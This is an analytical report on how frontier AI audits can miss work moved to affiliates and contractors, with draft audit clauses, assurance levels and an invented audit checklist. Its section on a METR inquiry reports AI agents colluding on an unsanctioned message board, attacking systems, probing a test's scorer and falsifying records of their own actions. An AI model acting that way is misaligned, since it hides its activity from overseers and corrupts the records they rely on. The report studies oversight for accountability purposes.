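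Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to reporters. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

It is unclear from the public statements whose account is right. Without a clear explanation, other employees cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, though a company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, and privacy can limit what it says afterwards. Korbak, who is a party to the dispute, said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. Such caution would be understandable under either account. In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI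 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, and METR was one of four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. But employees' conversations with some assessors are tightly controlled. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee contacts Apollo Research without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet exist for such arrangements.

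Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and give readers some warning of a gap, but they would not protect an employee who wanted to tell Apollo about undeclared work without OpenAI finding out.

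California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on the day it signed the agreements. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims concern the security and monitoring of OpenAI's model tests, so the case may not clarify why the researchers lost their jobs.

### Privacy, trade secrets and chilled research

Monitoring researchers closely enough to find hidden work could expose their private lives. Scher warns that some of the mechanisms could be used for political repression or excessive surveillance if governments introduced them without safeguards. An auditor can avoid much of this by examining only work accounts and devices, and by using automated searches that report only relevant results. However, staff can still discuss undeclared work on their own phones, where the auditor will not see it. Protected reporting channels address this gap better than a right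 to search personal phones would.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the most sensitive records may also be the most useful. Anthropic's agreement to give METR employee-like access excludes model architectures (the internal designs of its models) because of a reasonable fear of leaks. But if a sister company developed a new architecture, the exclusion could keep METR from seeing the best evidence of that work. The developer could let one reviewer inspect the design on site and report only where it came from and who tested it, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

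Researchers may also avoid unusual ideas if they expect to have to justify every experiment. Scher suggests that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance, but he acknowledges that the effects of research are hard to predict. He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. An audit should have a much smaller effect, because it requires disclosure but does not forbid the research.

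Exempting small experiments would reduce the burden further, but Barnett's estimate suggests that an exemption for anyone using fewer than eight H100s could cover half of the important innovations. A better rule would require disclosure once a method enters one of the developer's frontier models, however few chips its inventors used. Alder Research could then test ideas freely, and Alder Models would have to record the origin of those it adopted. The auditor would learn about the successful methods, but not about failed or unfinished research that might itself be dangerous.

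## Writing the audit's terms and judging the finished report

An auditor needs consent to read a sister company's logs or interview a contractor's staff. A developer has more reason to arrange that consent before an audit starts than after the auditor has found something odd. The people who negotiate the terms of engagement (the contract between developer and auditor) therefore decide much of what the auditor can discover. No US law or bill on frontier models gives an auditor a clear right to enter an affiliate, so a lot depends on this contract.

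### Six clauses that make relocation visible

The wording below is for the 2028 audit of Alder Models. A lawyer would need to tighten it, but it covers the main ways work could leave the audit's scope unnoticed.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Entities and sites | Schedule A lists every entity and site that the audit covers, with dates. Schedule B lists every linked entity that it leaves out, with the reason. |
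| Additions | An entity or site joins Schedule A on the day it starts covered work on an Alder model. |
| Notice | Alder will tell the auditor 14 days before it moves covered work or unreleased weights to a place outside Schedule A, or within 24 hours afterwards in an emergency. |
| Access | Alder will obtain for the auditor the same access at the new place as at the old one, or explain in writing why it cannot. |
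| Wider scope | The auditor may add an entity, site or model by giving written reasons. If Alder objects, an independent mediator will decide within ten working days. |
| Refusals | The report will describe every refusal or restriction, who imposed it, the reason given and what the auditor could not test as a result. |

The two schedules prevent a later argument about whether a site was ever in scope. They also let a reader see that somebody considered Alder Payments, the billing subsidiary, and had a reason to leave it out. Alder's staff have to spend time on them, and Alder has to hand over a description of its group's structure that a competitor would like to have.

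Without the rule on additions, a subsidiary founded in March would stay outside the audit until the parties negotiated the next year's terms. The rule makes the fee less predictable, since nobody knows in January how many sites will do covered work by December. But the rule depends on what work an entity does, not on who owns it, so the audit wouldn't grow if Alder bought a dozen companies that never work with a frontier model.

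If Alder gives no notice of a move, the auditor may learn of it ten months later, after a contractor has deleted its logs and the engineers have left. Because cloud software shifts jobs between data centres all day, the draft requires notice only for places outside Schedule A. Even so, a 14-day wait could hold up an urgent project, and the notice might reveal plans Alder has not yet shared with its own staff.

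Brundage and colleagues suggest a way to give the notice clause some force. Under what they call live certification, each conclusion comes with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion lapses or drops to a lower grade. Alder's terms could make location one of the conditions. If Alder then moved its fine-tuning team without notice, the auditor's conclusion about fine-tuning would lapse from the day of the move, while its conclusion about security at the data centres could stand.

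The access clause stops Alder from announcing a move and then denying the auditor access to the new site. It may be the hardest clause for Alder to accept, because other people have to agree to it. The other owners of Birch Labs, the joint venture, might ask for a better price or a say in who the auditor is, and foreign law may rule out access. Alder could still move the work, since none of the six clauses forbids it. The report would then show that the auditor could not follow the work.

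The right to widen the scope matters because auditors often discover what they should have asked for only after they start. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this right, and warn that with a narrow scope a company can meet its commitments in form but not in substance. The developer's worry about an open-ended bill could be eased with a reserve. On a $1 million audit, for example, the auditor might spend up to $200,000 on additions before needing Alder's approval for more. The mediator has a deadline because a dispute that lasts until the audit ends has the same effect as a refusal.

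The duty to report refusals does some harm to the developer's reputation, even when it has a good reason to refuse. Legal privilege is a legitimate ground for withholding a document, but a reader may still suspect the developer of hiding something serious. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and cite the rules of financial auditing as a precedent. Those rules are milder than the term "adverse inferences" suggests. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion, or declines to give one if the possible effects are both material and pervasive. By analogy, if Alder Research withheld its training logs, the auditor would leave open whether it had trained a secret model.

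### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits with the same schedules can differ greatly in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level includes the access provided at the levels below it. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | Duration and cost | What it lets an auditor conclude about undisclosed activity |
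|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, written statements from the company | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Nothing, because the auditor takes the company's account largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company allocates computing power, interviews across departments | Several months or more, $1 million or more | Very little, because the auditor assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it |
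| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, detailed accounting of computing power, authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | That no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, if the accounting is good enough |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | That even fairly small hidden training runs are unlikely |

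Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon, and they were very uncertain about both dates. An audit at the level they recommend for today's leading developers therefore could not detect a hidden training run.

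The definitions of the levels refer to "the company" without specifying whether that includes its affiliates or contractors. The subcontractors they mention work for the auditor. Brundage and colleagues come closest to addressing relocated work when they warn about "portfolio blindness", which means auditing the most visible system and missing a riskier one. Their list of systems an auditor might overlook includes custom model weights that a developer has transferred to a customer's data centre.

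This omission matters most at the higher levels. At AAL-3, the auditor presumes that all of the company's activities are in scope. If "the company" means Alder Models, the auditor could account for every chip-hour in the company's data centres and truthfully report no undisclosed run, while Alder Research trained a model on rented chips. Defining the company as the whole group would bring in Alder Research but still leave out Dogwood AI and Cedar Testing, the independent firms that test Alder's models. An AAL-3 audit also cannot detect sophisticated deception in which several parties collude, such as Alder and a contractor that hides work for it.

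The terms should therefore assign a level to each entity, because one label for the whole group would hide how little the auditor knew about the partners. The auditor might offer AAL-2 for Alder Models and Alder Research, AAL-1 for the fine-tuning at Birch Labs, and no assurance about Dogwood.

### The METR inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

METR's inquiry of August 2026 into the Hugging Face breach examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated during the attack. It is a useful case because the published report details its own limits. The inquiry was separate from the review of OpenAI's monitoring system that METR and Redwood Research carried out the same summer.

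*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) briefly summarizes the audit's terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's report confirms all of these points but adds details that affect how to interpret them.

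The parties had planned only two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, after they pointed out gaps in the data. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the main model, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

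The only exception to OpenAI's right to redact was that the investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased some others. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing, but not always what it was.

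Auditors can learn most from how METR tested whether its data was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more. METR also had a copy of the message board on which the agents had coordinated without permission. It picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced only a quarter, which showed that most of the relevant activity was missing from METR's data.

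OpenAI then shared a set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and believed it had identified the agent behind six more. The fuller data changed METR's findings by showing that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, with clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts.

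METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. With one failure in a sample of 100, a standard calculation at 95 per cent confidence gives a lower limit of about 95 per cent, so "well over" is slightly too strong if it rests on that sample alone. The test started from the message board, so it could not reveal agents that had communicated only through other channels. METR searched for such channels and judged that they carried a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI supplied both sets of records, which makes the test weaker than one that starts from an outsider's records.

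| Possible conclusion | Does the inquiry support it? |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Yes, as an estimate based on an AI system's sorting of the transcripts |
| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked | Yes, with some caution, because METR relied heavily on AI analysis that it describes as often unreliable |
| The agents attacked nobody else from the same message board | No, other targets were out of scope |
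| A particular part of the model's training caused the behaviour | No, the causes in training were out of scope |
| The model would not do something worse in other conditions | No, this was out of scope and METR could not query the model |
| OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes are adequate | No, both were out of scope |
| OpenAI's affiliates and contractors had no similar incidents | No, none of the seven questions concerned them |

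The dates also limited the inquiry. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and METR worked almost entirely on the last week. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. It has also said that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, so an inquiry with a later end date would have included an attack on the developer itself.

A narrow first inquiry was still a sensible choice. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the root causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. But it would be a mistake to treat METR's report as an audit of OpenAI, and METR does not claim that it is one.

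METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits for its analysis. It also disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. Readers should want this kind of information from every auditor, but few volunteer it.

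### Periodic audits and embedded evaluators

A periodic auditor reconstructs a developer's work from records after it has happened. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with continuing access, and may notice a project leaving while the move is still under way. If Alder moved a fine-tuning team to Birch Labs in March 2028, an embedded evaluator could hear about it that week, but an auditor who began work in January 2029 would arrive ten months after the move.

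In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators with employee-level access. By December the two companies had made quite different arrangements. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives most of the terms of Anthropic's arrangement.

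| Developer and evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto on findings; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
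| Anthropic and Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Early stage, more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | One topic each, under agreements of 16 November | Apollo needs confirmation before it publishes what employees tell it |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which thezvi considers plausible. The Accord leaves each company to decide what access to give, so both views can be right.

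Neither developer appears to have disclosed which legal entities its evaluators may enter. CNA describes METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems, and press accounts of OpenAI's agreements describe the topics covered. It is unclear whether METR's six people could follow a project to an affiliate, a contractor or a foreign site. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Disclosing those limits would at least let readers know if an evaluator had been refused a visit to an affiliate.

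Anthropic understandably excludes customer data from what METR can see. But a sister company or partner can also be a customer. If Alder Models had the same exclusion and sold model access to Alder Research, an evaluator might be unable to see what Alder Research did with the model. The terms could avoid this by applying the exclusion only to customers that are neither part of the group nor its development partners.

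California may set rules for these arrangements. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The group does not appear to have published a recommendation by early December, so people drafting terms can't rely on one yet.

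Embedding makes evaluators less independent. They share an office with the developer's staff and may come to see problems as the staff do, and they depend on the developer for their passes and computers. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a large body of outside auditors with more independence but less access.

Their experiments suggest that the value of access depends on the task. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each one's size, number of queries and access to a model's internals. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive when the auditor had to detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Some internal access helped a great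 deal in detecting lies by large language models, but more access was not always better.

For some tests, a developer that won't reveal its model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead, but not where the auditor suspects faked answers. These were simulations, two of them on small classifiers. In every case the auditor already had a model to examine, so the results don't show how to find a model that the developer has left out.

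The two kinds of audit work best together. An embedded evaluator can notice a move early, and a periodic auditor can compare the developer's account with suppliers' records and reconcile its chip-hours. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix, with deep reviews of governance once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a major training run, and automated monitoring of what changes daily. Alder's terms could make a notice of relocation another event that triggers an extra review.

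### The case against a wide scope

A wide scope costs more, though the fee is a small part of a large developer's budget. If ten companies in the Alder group each needed an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, the total would be $10 million, less than half a per cent of the roughly $2.3 billion that Alder Models alone spends on AI development each year. For a developer that only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years, the same total would be a more significant 3 per cent of annual spending. Staff time and delays would add to both figures.

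The supply of auditors limits audits more than money does. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and ten teams of that size would need sixty people. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics to enlarge the pool, but that takes time. If the law required wide audits before there were enough competent auditors, developers would get shallow ones. The depth of the audit therefore has to vary by entity. An auditor can check in a day that Alder Payments has no chips and no weights, and spend the months saved on Alder Research.

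A wide scope can also undermine the auditor's independence. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees raises doubts about whether the firm can risk criticising it. Suppose a firm earns $20 million a year from other clients. A $1 million audit of Alder Models would bring in about 5 per cent of its income, and a $10 million audit of the whole group would bring in a third. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has so few developers that auditors may struggle to stay below the usual limits. Splitting the group's audit between firms would reduce the dependence, but one lead auditor would need to keep an overall view.

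Confidentiality is a stronger objection. Adding an entity to the audit exposes its secrets to more outsiders, and the same auditors may work for several rivals. Brundage and colleagues point to a practice from company takeovers, where a separate "clean team" studies sensitive records and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. They also suggest using AI systems to summarise material too sensitive to share. These measures reduce the risk of a leak without removing it. I think that risk justifies restricting who sees a record and where, but not leaving an entity out of the report altogether, since its name and role are rarely secret.

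Critics could also argue that a wide audit makes it unclear who is responsible for what. If the auditor may add entities, Alder's managers might stop keeping a careful list and blame the auditor for whatever it misses. If there are several audit firms, each may assume that another has checked the contractor. The terms can limit this by making Alder answerable for Schedule A and one lead auditor answerable for testing it. Brundage and colleagues note evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

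Auditors also face a legal risk, because they usually have far less capital than the developers they examine. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may turn down the riskiest clients if a single lawsuit could ruin an auditor. They suggest legally protecting good-faith work, provided that the auditor follows established practice and somebody remains liable for harm. A right to widen the scope makes this protection more important, since an auditor who could have added a site but didn't would be an obvious target for a lawsuit.

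### Whether audits give false comfort

Some critics doubt that more auditing would help. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues against a proposal from Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Under that proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license private verification organisations. Developers that chose to join and passed verification would gain partial protection from legal liability.

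Scholl expects the verifiers to demand only the legal minimum and compete on speed and cost, because a strict verifier would lose clients. Like Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, he compares audits with bond ratings before 2008. The government-approved rating agencies lost income as soon as a client left, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away. He adds that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product, since they would not bear all the harm if it failed.

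Defenders of audits accept much of this diagnosis. Brundage and colleagues write that paying auditors the same whatever they find is not enough, because the auditor still hopes for the next contract. They want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to rely on evaluators with full editorial control.

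Another remedy is to assign auditors at random, so that no developer can choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. His objection is persuasive for model testing, where methods are immature and new ideas matter, but much weaker for checking a list of entities against company registers and invoices. A regulator could randomly assign an auditor to check the list and let the developer choose who tests its models.

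Scholl's argument applies especially to scope. An auditor that wins a client by agreeing to cover fewer entities risks much less embarrassment than one that passes a dangerous model that later fails, because few readers will notice what is missing. Voluntary terms won't solve this, since a developer can always look for an auditor who asks for less. A law or a common standard would have to set a minimum scope for all auditors, and until one does, readers have to check the scope themselves.

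### A checklist applied to an invented report

Suppose that Elm Assurance, an invented audit firm, publishes this summary in March 2029:

> We examined Alder Models' compliance with its safety framework from 1 January to 31 December 2028. Management gave us a list of the company's frontier models and computing sites. We tested all three models, visited both data centres and matched 97 per cent of available chip-hours to logged jobs. At the end of June, the company finished transferring its further-training team to Alder Norway, a wholly owned subsidiary. We received all the information we requested. In our opinion, Alder Models substantially complied with its framework.

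Every sentence could be true. The table puts nine questions to it.

| Question for the reader | Answer from Elm's summary |
|---|---|
| Which entities, sites, models and dates does the audit cover? | One company, two data centres, three models and the year 2028. Alder Norway is not among them. |
| Who made the list, and what did the auditor compare it with? | Management made it. Elm mentions no supplier's invoice, company register or other outside record. |
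| Did work, staff or weights move during the period? | Yes. A whole team moved, and Elm gives no account of its work afterwards. |
| Which contractors and partners could run the models or held the weights? | Unknown. Elm may not have asked. |
| How much computing power remains unexplained, and at which sites? | 3 per cent at the two data centres, and an unknown amount everywhere else. |
| Did anyone refuse or restrict access? | Elm received all it requested, which would also be true if it never asked about Norway. |
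| What level of assurance applies to each entity? | Elm gives none. |
| Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit the report? | Unknown. |
| What would make the conclusion out of date? | Elm lists no conditions, although the move had already changed who did the work. |

The 97 per cent figure is useful because it rules out a complete frontier training run of 10^26 operations in the unexplained chip-hours at the two data centres. With 100,000 H100s there, the unexplained 3 per cent comes to about 26 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations at the efficiency assumed earlier. But if Alder Norway ran 5,000 H100s from July to December, it could have performed 3.2 × 10^25 operations of further training without affecting Elm's percentage.

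The transfer may have an ordinary explanation, such as cheap Norwegian electricity, but either way the opinion covers further training only until June. Before relying on it for the rest of the year, an investor or regulator should ask Alder for the transfer agreement, a list of everyone who could download the weights, and the Norwegian site's chip and job records. Elm should be able to say whether it asked for them.

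If Elm did ask and Alder refused, the summary should have included a paragraph like this one:

> From 1 July, Alder Norway carried out further training on two of the three models. We asked for access to its staff and records on 4 September. Alder declined, citing local employment law, and did not offer remote access to the records. We therefore give no opinion on further training after 30 June, or on the security of any weights held in Norway.
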